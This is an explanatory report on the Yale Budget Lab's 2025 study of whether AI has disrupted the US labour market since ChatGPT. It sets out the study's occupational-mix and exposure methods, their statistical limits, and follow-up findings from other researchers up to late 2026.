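# The Yale Budget Lab's study of AI and US jobs since ChatGPT

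## What the study asked and what data it used

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* is a study of how US employment changed in the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published it on 1 October 2025. Its authors are Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). Gimbel is the Budget Lab's executive director. Kinder was then a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

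Gimbel founded the Budget Lab at Yale Law School in April 2024 with Natasha Sarin, a law professor there, and the economist Danny Yagan. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*, all three had worked on economic policy in the Biden administration. New Haven Independent's *Think Tank Preps For Tax Showdown* describes the lab as nonpartisan. The lab usually estimates how tax cuts, tariffs and other federal proposals would affect the economy, often over decades, and it publishes its methods and code. The AI study differs from this usual work because it doesn't evaluate a policy.

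The study came out after several months of alarming news about AI and work. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In August the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using payroll records, that employment of the youngest workers had fallen in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI. The same month a Reuters poll of 4,446 adults found 71% concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025).

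The job market gave people some reason to believe that AI was taking jobs. Employers were laying off few workers but also hiring few. Youth unemployment had reached 10.5%, the highest since 2016, and more than a quarter of unemployed Americans had been out of work for over six months, according to Roytburg (2025), in *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*. Gimbel told Roytburg that the main causes were a slowing economy, an ageing population and a decline in immigration. A graduate who cannot find a first job cannot tell whether one of these or AI is responsible, and the headline unemployment rate does not separate their effects.

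People at Anthropic have since challenged some of the alarm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that Amodei was changing his message by May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, argued in a July 2026 essay that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. In October 2025, though, the Budget Lab's answer contradicted much of what the public was hearing.

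The researchers asked whether the labour market is changing at a different pace than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and whether there is evidence of effects on employment across the whole economy (Alleyne 2025, *Yale Study*). They concluded that the broader labour market "has not experienced a discernible disruption" since ChatGPT's release (quoted in Alleyne 2025). The mix of jobs was changing a little faster than in the earlier periods, but this had begun before ChatGPT, and they found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The lab has kept updating the work, and in its analysis of 14 October 2026 it still found no clear sign of an effect on employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*).

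### Counting jobs

The reasoning behind the first question starts with the occupational mix, the share of employed people who work in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* argues that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most open to automation should hold a shrinking share of workers. Displaced workers would move to other occupations or become unemployed, and either way the mix would change. A researcher can then compare the speed of that change with its speed in earlier decades without deciding beforehand which occupations AI threatens.

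The measure misses two kinds of change. First, it tracks each occupation's share of workers, so it would not change if every occupation lost 5% of its workers. That is one reason the authors also looked at the unemployed. Second, it misses changes within an occupation. An accountant who hands half the day's work to a chatbot and keeps the job is still counted as an accountant. Friedman, who writes a newsletter on AI and economics, mainly complains that work may be changing in ways the official categories cannot capture. His complaint is fair but limited, because the fear that prompted the study was about people losing their jobs, and the official categories do capture mass job loss.

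The figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the national unemployment rate. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), contacting about 60,000 eligible households by telephone or in person. The survey covers civilians aged 16 and over, except those in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, according to the BLS's *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*.

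Interviewers ask about each household member's work and job search during one week, generally the one containing the 12th of the month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook for the survey, *Current Population Survey*, gives the definitions. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work that week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no work that week, been available for it and actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff don't need to have looked. Someone without work who has given up looking counts as neither employed nor unemployed.

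The interviewers also record each person's occupation. For people with two jobs, they record the one with the longer hours, and for unemployed people, they record the last job held. This lets researchers check whether unemployed people increasingly come from occupations that AI could affect. But graduates who have never had a job have no last occupation to report, so if a company stops hiring beginners, the graduates it would have hired are not counted as unemployed people from that occupation.

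The CPS measures the country well but small groups within it poorly because of sampling error, the difference between a sample and the whole population that arises by chance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains this in *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*. In 2018, the date of the handbook, the survey collected information each month on about 105,000 people aged 16 and over. As a rough calculation, if 60% of them had jobs, the sample included about 63,000 workers, and an occupation that employs one worker in a thousand would appear as about 63 respondents. At the 90% confidence level the Bureau generally uses, chance alone would spread that count by about 13 in either direction, so a real 10% fall in the occupation's employment could not be distinguished from chance. If a tenth of those respondents were in their early twenties, there would be only about six of them, give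 or take four.

For a broad group containing a tenth of all workers, the same calculation gives a margin of about 2%. It treats the CPS as a simple random sample, which it is not, so the figures are only a guide. Pooling several months helps, but the gain is limited because the Census Bureau interviews each household eight times over 16 months, so neighbouring months contain many of the same people. Nolan (2025) reported in *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* that the study's authors had warned that their sample was small. The warning applies most to the findings on recent graduates and least to those on the economy as a whole.

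### Exposure and usage

To answer the second question, the authors had to identify which occupations AI might affect, and they used two kinds of measure. AI exposure estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. According to the Brookings account, the study's highly exposed jobs are those with the largest percentage of tasks on which ChatGPT could save a worker significant time. AI usage measures how much people actually use AI for an occupation's tasks. The study took its exposure measure from OpenAI and its usage measure from Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

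The authors found little correlation between occupations' theoretical exposure to AI and their actual use of Claude. Coding dominated the Claude conversations and writing was also overrepresented, while many occupations with similar theoretical exposure barely appeared.

Clerical work is the clearest case. Citing the study's comparison, a 2026 Brookings review of the research notes that several clerical and office administration occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage. A payroll clerk, for example, might spend much of the day checking timesheets, reconciling entries and answering the same few questions from staff. A language model could speed up most of that work, so a task-by-task rating would give the job a high exposure score. But the employer may forbid staff to paste salary records into an outside company's chatbot, the payroll software may not connect to one, and somebody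 has to answer for a wrong payment. If the clerk keeps working the old way for these reasons, few payroll tasks will appear in Claude's records. The co-authors list privacy, security, liability and data availability among the obstacles that have held back adoption at work.

Neither measure counts threatened jobs. Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people's jobs* lists among the study's limitations that exposure is largely theoretical. Gimbel gave Roytburg the example of radiologists, whom many people once expected to be among the first to lose their jobs to automation. They now rely heavily on AI imaging tools and are more numerous and better paid than ever. Usage records real behaviour, but only among the customers of one company, whose model Claude has a particular reputation for coding. The co-authors called on Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the other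 leading developers to release their own usage data.

Automation is AI use that does a task in place of the worker, and augmentation is AI use that helps the worker do it. A customer service agent who asks Claude to improve a draft reply is augmenting. If the company connects Claude to its inbox and lets it answer customers directly, the company has automated the task. In the Anthropic data that the Brookings account cites, about half of chatbot use was augmentation. Among business customers who built Claude into their own software through an API, 77% of the tasks they gave it were automation.

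Kinder thinks job losses would come from the second kind of use, and told Roytburg that displacement happens "when the business redesigns the workflow with AI", not when one worker turns to a chatbot. This is plausible, but the labels describe tasks and don't show what happens to jobs. If AI makes five agents faster, their employer may need only four, while a clerk who loses one tedious task to software may spend longer on the rest. Only the employment data can show whether either kind of use has reduced employment.

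### The scope the authors claimed

The co-authors cautioned in the Brookings account that their method might miss the equivalent of a small fire on the stove, but would clearly detect a house burning down. Kinder used the same comparison with reporters and concluded, "Our paper does not say there's been no impact." She told Roytburg that a translator or a customer service representative might have lost work, and that those losses would be real without amounting to disruption of the whole economy.

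The study doesn't estimate how many job losses a "stove fire" could involve, but the number could be large. Suppose an occupation employs 1% of American workers and loses a fifth of its jobs. That would be a disaster for the people in it, but it would affect only 0.2% of all workers, or about 320,000 people in a workforce of roughly 160 million, and ordinary movement between occupations could easily hide it. The study's result is therefore compatible with serious harm in particular occupations, as its co-authors acknowledged. They wrote that their analysis fits with early signs that AI is putting some people at the start of their careers out of work, but that it could fit equally well with a weakening labour market hurting the same people.

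They also looked only at the past. Kinder called the work a "temperature check" on the Brookings podcast *Are students and workers ready for AI?* (Dews, Kinder and Winthrop, 2025) and said, "We are not forecasting the future." She thinks three years is a short time for workplaces to reorganise around a new technology, and some of her other research at Brookings suggests that AI could eventually disrupt many white-collar jobs.

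The study is limited evidence against Amodei's warning, which covered the one to five years after May 2025. The study's 33 months of data ended around August 2025, only about three months into that period. The data count against the belief that mass displacement was already under way, but they cannot test a prediction about 2030. The Budget Lab said the picture could change at any point, so it promised to keep monitoring the labour market every month.

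## Comparing the change in jobs with the computer and internet eras

To compare one period with another, the authors needed a single number for how far the occupational mix had moved. They used a dissimilarity index, Datamation reported. The standard formula is:

D = ½ Σ |share of occupation i now − its share at the base date|

The study measures how much the mix of jobs has changed by taking each occupation's share of employed people today, subtracting its share at a chosen starting date, ignoring the minus signs, adding up the differences and halving the total.

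| Occupation | Share at the base date | Share now | Change, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
| Sales | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| Care | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

The changes add up to 6 points, so D is 3%. The formula halves the sum because every shift appears in it twice, here as the 3 points that office work lost and the 3 points that sales and care gained. Three workers in every hundred would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

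The index doesn't measure how many people changed occupation. If three office workers retire and three graduates start in sales and care, D is still 3%. If a nurse and a teacher swap careers, D stays at zero. *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (Urwin, 2025) mistakenly presents the study's figures as the percentage of workers who switched jobs.

### Three eras on one chart

In his 2026 review for Brookings, the economist Jed Kolko gives the base dates for the earlier eras as 1984 for commercial computers and 1996 for the commercial internet. The base date for AI is November 2022. Each curve starts at zero and shows how far the mix of jobs had moved by each month after its base date. Overlaying the curves lets a reader compare August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, with the same stage of the computer era (around 1987) and the internet era (around 1999).

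The choice of base dates affects the comparison. IBM began selling its personal computer in 1981, so some offices had owned one for three years by 1984, when the computer period starts. The AI period starts with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when, as Gimbel told Charter, people were not relying on it for tasks at work. Any effect of AI should therefore look a little smaller next to that of computers than it would if every period started at a product launch.

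Even so, the recent curve is the steepest of the three. The study says that the mix was changing faster than in the past but that "it is not a large difference" (quoted by Nolan). Friedman puts the gap with the internet era at roughly one percentage point. In a workforce of about 160 million, that is about 1.6 million more people who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The one-point gap is more reliable than the levels behind it, because the press accounts are second-hand and one of them contradicts itself. Urwin gives just under 5% for the ChatGPT era, about 6% for computers and just over 7% for the internet, which would make the recent change the slowest. He then writes that AI would affect one percent more workers than the internet did. The numbers would make sense if the 7% were for ChatGPT and the 6% for the internet, but that is a guess.

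The authors had a second reason for not blaming AI. Most of the recent shifts were already under way in 2021, according to Nolan, and Kolko's review found no acceleration after ChatGPT came out. Because this pre-trend began before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT can't have started the faster change, though AI could still have kept it going. If the disruption from the pandemic was fading by 2023 while AI was beginning to move people between occupations, the overall pace of change could have stayed steady. There is no particular evidence that this happened, but the curve for the whole economy can't rule it out.

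### Information, finance and professional services

If AI were behind the change in the mix of jobs, the effect should be clearest in industries that do the kind of work chatbots are good at, so the Yale Budget Lab looked at industries separately. Datamation reported that the mix shifted more in information, financial activities, and professional and business services than in the economy as a whole, with the largest shift in information. Information includes publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Urwin gives the index for information as 14% after 33 months.

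This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to Urwin, the change in all three industries after ChatGPT's launch differs little from the change earlier in 2022 or in 2021. Datamation adds that these industries have been volatile since before 2021.

Some of the 14% may also be noise. Sampling error always pushes the index up, because the formula ignores the direction of each error and so the errors cannot cancel out. If the true shares in the table had stayed at 50, 30 and 20% but the survey happened to find 51, 29.5 and 19.5%, D would be 1% with no change in jobs at all. For K occupations of equal size and n respondents at each date, the index that chance alone would produce is about:

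√((K − 1) / (πn))

With 20 occupations and 63,000 workers, roughly one month of the Current Population Survey, the formula gives noise of 1%. The information sector employs about 2% of American workers, or about 1,260 of those respondents, which raises the noise to 7%. Pooling several months reduces the noise, while using a finer list of occupations increases it. These figures are rough and do not reconstruct the study's own calculation, but they suggest that comparing the information sector with its own past is much more useful than comparing it with the whole economy, where the sample is about fifty times larger.

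### A longer record

Both of the study's historical benchmarks come from a period when the mix of US jobs changed relatively little. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) used census and survey data to follow occupations back to 1880. Their measure, which they call churn, is twice the dissimilarity index because it adds up the same changes without halving the total. They calculated it decade by decade for 20 broad groups of occupations.

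The most volatile period they found was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points. Transport work fell from 15% to 8% as Americans moved from railways to cars, while professional and administrative jobs grew quickly. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest in the record. *False Alarmism* (2017), by ITIF, a think tank that favours faster technological innovation, had reached a similar result with data going back to 1850 and called US occupational churn historically low.

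The Budget Lab found the mix of jobs changing slightly faster than in the computer and internet eras, when it changed slowly by historical standards. Kolko's review for Brookings, which covers a wider range of decades, shows that the mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but less than in the 1910s, the 1940s or the 1950s. The comparison doesn't make losing a job in 2024 any easier, but it does show that the country has absorbed larger shifts without mass unemployment, and over a period that most people remember as prosperous.

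Deming and colleagues found that churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s. When they extended the period to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Part of the increase must come from measuring over twelve years instead of nine, which gives the mix of jobs more time to change. Most of 2020 to 2022 came before ChatGPT, and the pandemic is the most likely cause of the rest of the increase.

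Technology also played a part in the change. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023. Deming and colleagues link this to online shops such as Amazon, which had used predictive AI to set prices and recommend products since at least the mid-2010s. Their evidence that AI contributed is only suggestive. Still, the fact that the change began before ChatGPT is a good argument against blaming chatbots but a weaker one against blaming AI in general.

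### What the index can miss

The index stays at zero when every occupation shrinks by the same proportion, and it also does not measure age. If a company stopped hiring customer service agents in their twenties but kept its older agents longer, the index would not change as long as the total number of agents stayed the same. This matters for the Stanford research on young workers because a real decline confined to one age group could leave the overall mix of occupations almost unchanged.

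AI could even lower the index by slowing the growth of an occupation. Science, technology, engineering and maths jobs grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, according to Deming and colleagues, and computer occupations accounted for about 60% of that growth. Such growth adds to the change that the index measures. Suppose software developers were on course to rise from 2% to 2.5% of workers, but AI held them at 2%. There would be a fifth fewer developer jobs than without AI, yet the index would be up to half a point lower.

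Friedman takes his complaint about the official categories too far when he argues that a law firm could replace half its paralegals with AI without changing the occupation's share of workers. One firm could, but if law firms across the country did it, the share would halve and the index would change. But paralegals are a small occupation. If they were 0.3% of all workers, D would rise by only about 0.15 points, which is well within the noise.

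Friedman also thinks the survey misses freelancers. It counts them, but it doesn't measure how much work they have lost. Anyone with at least one paid hour a week counts as employed, so a translator whose paid work falls from 40 hours a week to five is still counted as an employed translator.

Finally, the index does not identify causes. It rises both when hospitals hire nurses for an ageing population and when companies cut clerks because of software. Deming and colleagues found that secretaries and similar front-office staff fell from 5.8% of jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024, so some of the change since November 2022 is probably the continuation of a decline that started with the word processor.

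### The argument from slow adoption

Kinder and her co-authors were not surprised to find so little change. They argue in their Brookings account that computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces because companies had to make other investments, workplace culture had to shift and regulation had to catch up. They think AI has so far looked like what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "AI as normal technology", a technology that spreads only as fast as organisations can absorb it. They contrast this with AI 2027, a set of forecasts in which AI takes off within a few years.

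Electricity is the best-known precedent. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, yet in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and in the early 1920s half of factory capacity still ran without electricity. Deming and colleagues say this was partly because owners had to rebuild their factories before they could use electric power to spread their machines along a production line. Steam power had required them to crowd the machines around a heavy central driveshaft. Until companies make investments like that, a new technology may have little effect on productivity or jobs.

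The co-authors acknowledge that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies, since anyone with a browser can use the latest model on the day it comes out, often for free, without buying a machine or laying a cable. The models also improve far faster than electric motors did. But the co-authors argue that easy access has not led to even use at work. Software developers and freelance editors can start straight away, while privacy and liability concerns hold back people in law, finance and medicine.

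The evidence on speed now favours the objection. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who survey working-age Americans, found in late 2024 that generative AI was spreading at work as fast as the personal computer had, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. AI adoption has since moved ahead of the computer's pace. The share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took. The tracker's August 2026 reading is lower, at 40.5%, so the latest level is uncertain, but a difference of a few points would not change the comparison with computers.

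In the same August survey, however, workers spent only 5.3% of their hours using generative AI, and it saved them about 2.1% of total work time. If employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut, they would have cut about 2% of jobs, which is a rough ceiling. A cut that large would be noticeable beside a one-point gap between eras, but employers can also use the time to get more done, and workers can keep some of it for themselves. The ceiling excludes the effect of systems that answer customers with no employee involved, because nobody reports those hours.

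Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on nearly 14,000 workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026, is the best check on the co-authors' reply. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Exposure measures predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but 16.8% do, which fits the co-authors' explanation very well. Other cases fit it badly. Around 80% of personal financial advisers use AI, and people use it to research laws and legal precedents more than exposure measures predict. Sensitive records seem to hold back adoption more reliably than being in a regulated profession does.

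Companies have also adopted AI more slowly than their employees. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of workers were using generative AI for work (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). Part of the gap arises because a count of firms gives small firms the same weight as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that weighting firms by employment raised the figure from 18% to 32%. The rest probably reflects workers who use a chatbot on their own initiative, which falls far short of an employer redesigning jobs around it. The share of businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

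Kinder's argument therefore explains 2025 well, but relying on it for much longer would be risky. The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Kolko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, takes a middle position. He expects the large effects to come only after businesses change how they operate, which can take years, partly because the managers who must decide may be putting their own jobs at risk. But he thinks AI is advancing too quickly, and is too easy to adopt, for the delay to be nearly as long as it was for steam.

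Slow adoption also limits what the comparison of eras can prove. Computers had changed the job market little by month 33 too, but they later changed it a great deal. AI's similar path is evidence against an unusually fast disruption, but it doesn't rule out a large one later. Gimbel told Charter that she disagrees with people who cite the lab's work to tell workers not to worry. For an earlier warning, Deming and colleagues suggest watching for large, steady declines in the employment share of the jobs most exposed to AI.

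## Testing whether exposed workers lost jobs, and the updates to October 2026

The dissimilarity index counts a job lost in data entry the same as a job lost in roofing. To look for AI's effects in particular, Gimbel and her co-authors grouped workers by their exposure to AI, then checked whether the most exposed were losing jobs.

### Employed workers

The researchers took their exposure scores from OpenAI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, explain how scores of this kind work. Raters, who may be people or GPT-4, go through an occupation's tasks one by one. A task counts in full if a language model alone would let a worker finish it in half the time. It counts as half a task if the worker would also need extra software. In the version the method's inventors prefer:

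exposure = (tasks the model alone speeds up + ½ × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks

If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, and a model alone speeds up six of them but would need extra software to speed up another eight, the score is (6 + 4) / 20, or 50%. The eight tasks that need extra software count half.

The researchers sorted occupations into low, medium and high exposure to AI and followed each group's share of employed people in the Current Population Survey (CPS). If AI were displacing workers, the high-exposure share would shrink, but Datamation reported that all three shares had been stable since early 2023.

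A flat share rules out only large job losses. Suppose the high-exposure group holds a third of 160 million workers and loses 5% of its jobs, about 2.7 million. Its share would fall by 1.1 percentage points. The sampling margin in a single month of the survey is roughly 0.3 points, so the researchers would almost certainly have detected the drop. A loss of 250,000 jobs would lower the share by a tenth of a point, which is too small to detect. Like the index, the shares don't show job growth that AI prevented.

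### Unemployed workers

The researchers also gave each unemployed person the exposure score of the job they had left, then averaged the scores by length of unemployment. A wave of AI layoffs should first raise the average among people who have just lost their jobs. If those people then struggled to find similar work, the average should also rise among the long-term unemployed.

According to Datamation, about 25% to 35% of the tasks in unemployed people's previous jobs were exposed to AI, and that share did not rise with length of unemployment.

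An average like this changes little, though, even when many exposed workers lose their jobs. If one unemployed person in ten had lost a job with a score of 60% and the other nine averaged 30%, the overall figure would be 33%. With about 7 million Americans unemployed, that three-point rise would represent about 700,000 people. The test should detect a shock of that size if it came quickly, but one a quarter as large, spread over two years, would be very hard to see.

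### The same tests with Claude's records

The researchers then repeated the analysis with the Claude usage data, separating automation from augmentation. If automation were eliminating jobs, occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude should be losing workers, and people from those occupations should make up a larger share of the unemployed. Datamation reported no clear relationship between any of the measures and changes in employment or unemployment.

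Most tasks never appear in Claude's records, which seriously weakens the usage test. If only two of the bookkeeper's 20 tasks appear, and Claude does both outright, a researcher who counts only the observed tasks will call the job 100% automated. Entering the missing tasks as zero lowers that to 10%. Across the whole workforce, the share of workers in "automation-heavy" occupations was about 70% by the first method and in the low single digits by the second. This gap makes the measure unusable for counting workers at risk. It is more useful for following a fixed group of occupations over time, provided the group contains the right ones.

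Claude's usage records may sort workers into the wrong groups. They overrepresent coding, writing, quantitative jobs, and the arts and media, and they match theoretical exposure poorly. If an insurer's claims clerks all use Microsoft's Copilot, that use doesn't appear in Claude's records, so the clerks would look almost untouched by AI. If errors like this are random, they mix affected and unaffected workers together and shrink any difference between the groups. A usage test could therefore show little difference because AI has done little or because the groups are wrong.

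This is why the researchers asked the AI companies for more data. Their Brookings account credits Anthropic with setting a precedent by publishing figures for individuals and businesses, and OpenAI with sharing summary statistics, but calls this a partial view. The business figures, which show a 77% automation share, matter most, because if job losses come from companies rebuilding their workflows, records of employees chatting with Claude would not show them.

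### Eckhardt and Goldschlag's version

Two months before the Yale study, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, ran a similar test on data from the same survey. They divided occupations into five equal groups, using a score based on the abilities each job requires, and compared the groups' unemployment rates. Researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) have since extended the comparison into 2026 in *What is really happening to jobs*.

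| Rise in the unemployment rate | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2025 (Eckhardt and Goldschlag) | 0.30 points | 0.94 points |
| 2022 to 2026 (SIEPR) | 0.77 points | 0.85 points |

Unemployment still rose less for the most exposed workers than for the least exposed, but the difference has almost disappeared. Subtracting one row from the other suggests that the most exposed workers' rate rose by nearly half a percentage point after early 2025, while the rate for the least exposed barely changed. This estimate is rough because part of the difference could come from the season in which each comparison ends. The least exposed group includes construction helpers, who have less work in winter.

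Highly exposed workers also have lower unemployment to begin with, so the same percentage-point rise is proportionally larger for them. If the rates had started at 2% and 6%, the increases in the SIEPR figures would be more than a third for the most exposed and about a seventh for the least exposed. Exposed workers tend to be more educated too, and a slowing economy often hits less educated workers first, so the early gap in favour of exposed workers doesn't show that AI was harmless to them.

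Eckhardt and Goldschlag also checked whether exposed workers were leaving the labour force or changing occupation, because unemployment figures exclude people who retire early and may exclude those who retrain. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force, and that likelihood had been roughly flat since 2022. They weren't changing occupation more often either, and their moves into less exposed work were well below the 2018 level.

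Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis with five measures of AI exposure. With three, they found no detectable difference in unemployment. With the other two, they found small relative rises of about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points for the most exposed workers. The 0.2-point rise came from a GPT-4-rated version of the same family of scores that the Budget Lab used. If the most exposed group is a fifth of the workforce, that rise is about 64,000 people. They called the differences "really quite small", which is fair for an economy of this size, but the result does depend on which measure is used.

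### A year of updates

The Budget Lab's conclusion has barely changed since October 2025. Press coverage of it needs careful reading because reporters often don't say which months of data they are describing.

*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, February 2026) covered what Rogelberg called a recent report from the lab. According to the report, the occupational mix had not changed fast enough to signal a massive shift, and people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before. Rogelberg doesn't say when the data ends, so she may be describing the original study or an update.

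Gimbel and Kendall also published a paper on exposure measures with Ryan Kulsakdinun in 2026, which Kolko's Brookings review cites as *Labor Market AI Exposure: What Do We Know?* In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading AI models rate identical tasks using the most common method. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. The estimated effect on county employment changed from negative and significant to positive and insignificant, depending on which model's ratings they used. A flat result based on one set of scores therefore deserves less trust than one that several sets agree on.

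Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* (2026) mentions a Budget Lab analysis that found no evidence that AI affected employment or wages. The October 2025 tests covered jobs and unemployment, so the wage result probably comes from separate work. The lab cautioned that the strength of the finding depends on whether researchers can distinguish the arrival of AI tools from other shocks to the labour market.

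*One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, Business Insider, 19 June 2026) reported that the lab saw "no connection" between AI usage and changes in employment or unemployment. Trends in exposure to AI were similar for people out of work for less than five weeks and for 27 weeks or more. The number of unemployed people from automated jobs also stayed fairly steady. Kelly doesn't say which month the data end in.

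In September, *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, presented a study of the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as news, although ChatGPT had by then been out for almost 46 months. The article repeats the original result and adds no evidence about 2026.

The analysis of 14 October 2026 appears to be the latest edition. EconoTimes reported that the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival. This is stronger evidence than the same result a year earlier, because the models had improved and more people were using them at work.

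### Slower hiring

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed paper from November, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving jobs any faster. The Budget Lab's tests did not pick up this pattern.

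Borovičková and Macaluso of the Richmond Fed also found, in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), that job-finding rates fell more among highly exposed workers. The drop was largest for those with stable employment histories, but Borovičková and Macaluso reported in *Aggregate or Structural* (2026) that this group is too small to explain the national trend. Less exposed workers account for roughly half of the decline since mid-2023. The researchers concluded that AI exposure is an important but not dominant factor.

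The Budget Lab looked for a buildup of exposed workers among the long-term unemployed, which should appear if they take longer to find work. Both results can be right, because longer job searches would barely raise the average exposure score. Suppose half of the people losing jobs come from occupations that score 50% and half from occupations that score 10%, for an average of 30%. If the more exposed half then take 10% longer to find work, the average among the unemployed rises to only 31%. The Fed economists directly tracked people moving in and out of unemployment, which is a better way to detect a slowdown in hiring.

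Their work doesn't establish that AI is the cause. Kolko points out that exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, or in how easily people can do the work remotely. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a study for Anthropic published in March, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though they saw hints that employers had slowed hiring of younger people.

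Tests on the unemployed may miss some young people, because graduates who stay on at university instead of looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. The Dallas Fed found in January 2026 that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer people were moving into jobs directly from outside the workforce.

The Budget Lab had compared the jobs of graduates aged 20 to 24 with those of graduates aged 25 to 34. Datamation reported that the difference had grown slightly, but the samples were small. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey to examine June, July and August 2026. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not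 looking for one, which raised the graduate rate by nearly two points. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it does not rule out a small effect.

By November, the press was starting to make this distinction. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggested that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

### Layoffs and "AI washing"

Much of the public alarm comes from companies that attribute layoffs to AI. Gimbel doubts many of these explanations. She told Rogelberg that a chief executive won't tell investors, "I totally mismanaged the macroeconomic situation", but will instead talk about a changing world and a more productive company. Critics call this "AI washing". Gimbel thinks that tariffs, lower immigration, the end of the pandemic hiring surge and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises explain the weak job market better than AI does.

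The numbers mostly support her. According to an Oxford Economics report that Rogelberg cites, companies attributed 55,000 US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all the cuts they announced. They blamed ordinary market and economic conditions for 245,000.

The monthly count then became erratic. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements or a change in what investors want to hear can swing a monthly count, so the 97% drop does not mean that AI became less able to replace people.

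But a company can also hide AI's effect by saying nothing. Layoff counts leave out jobs that employers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Human resources executives say that AI's influence is clearer in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR. This fits Kaymak's finding that exposed workers are not leaving their jobs any faster. Gimbel's argument therefore works well against tallies of layoff announcements but only weakly addresses concerns about hiring.

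### A recession as the next test

Gimbel expects the next big test to come with a recession, because companies under pressure have more reason to adopt labour-saving technology. She gave Rogelberg the example of the Napoleonic Wars, when trade restrictions pushed British mill owners to invest in machines such as the power loom, which displaced weavers.

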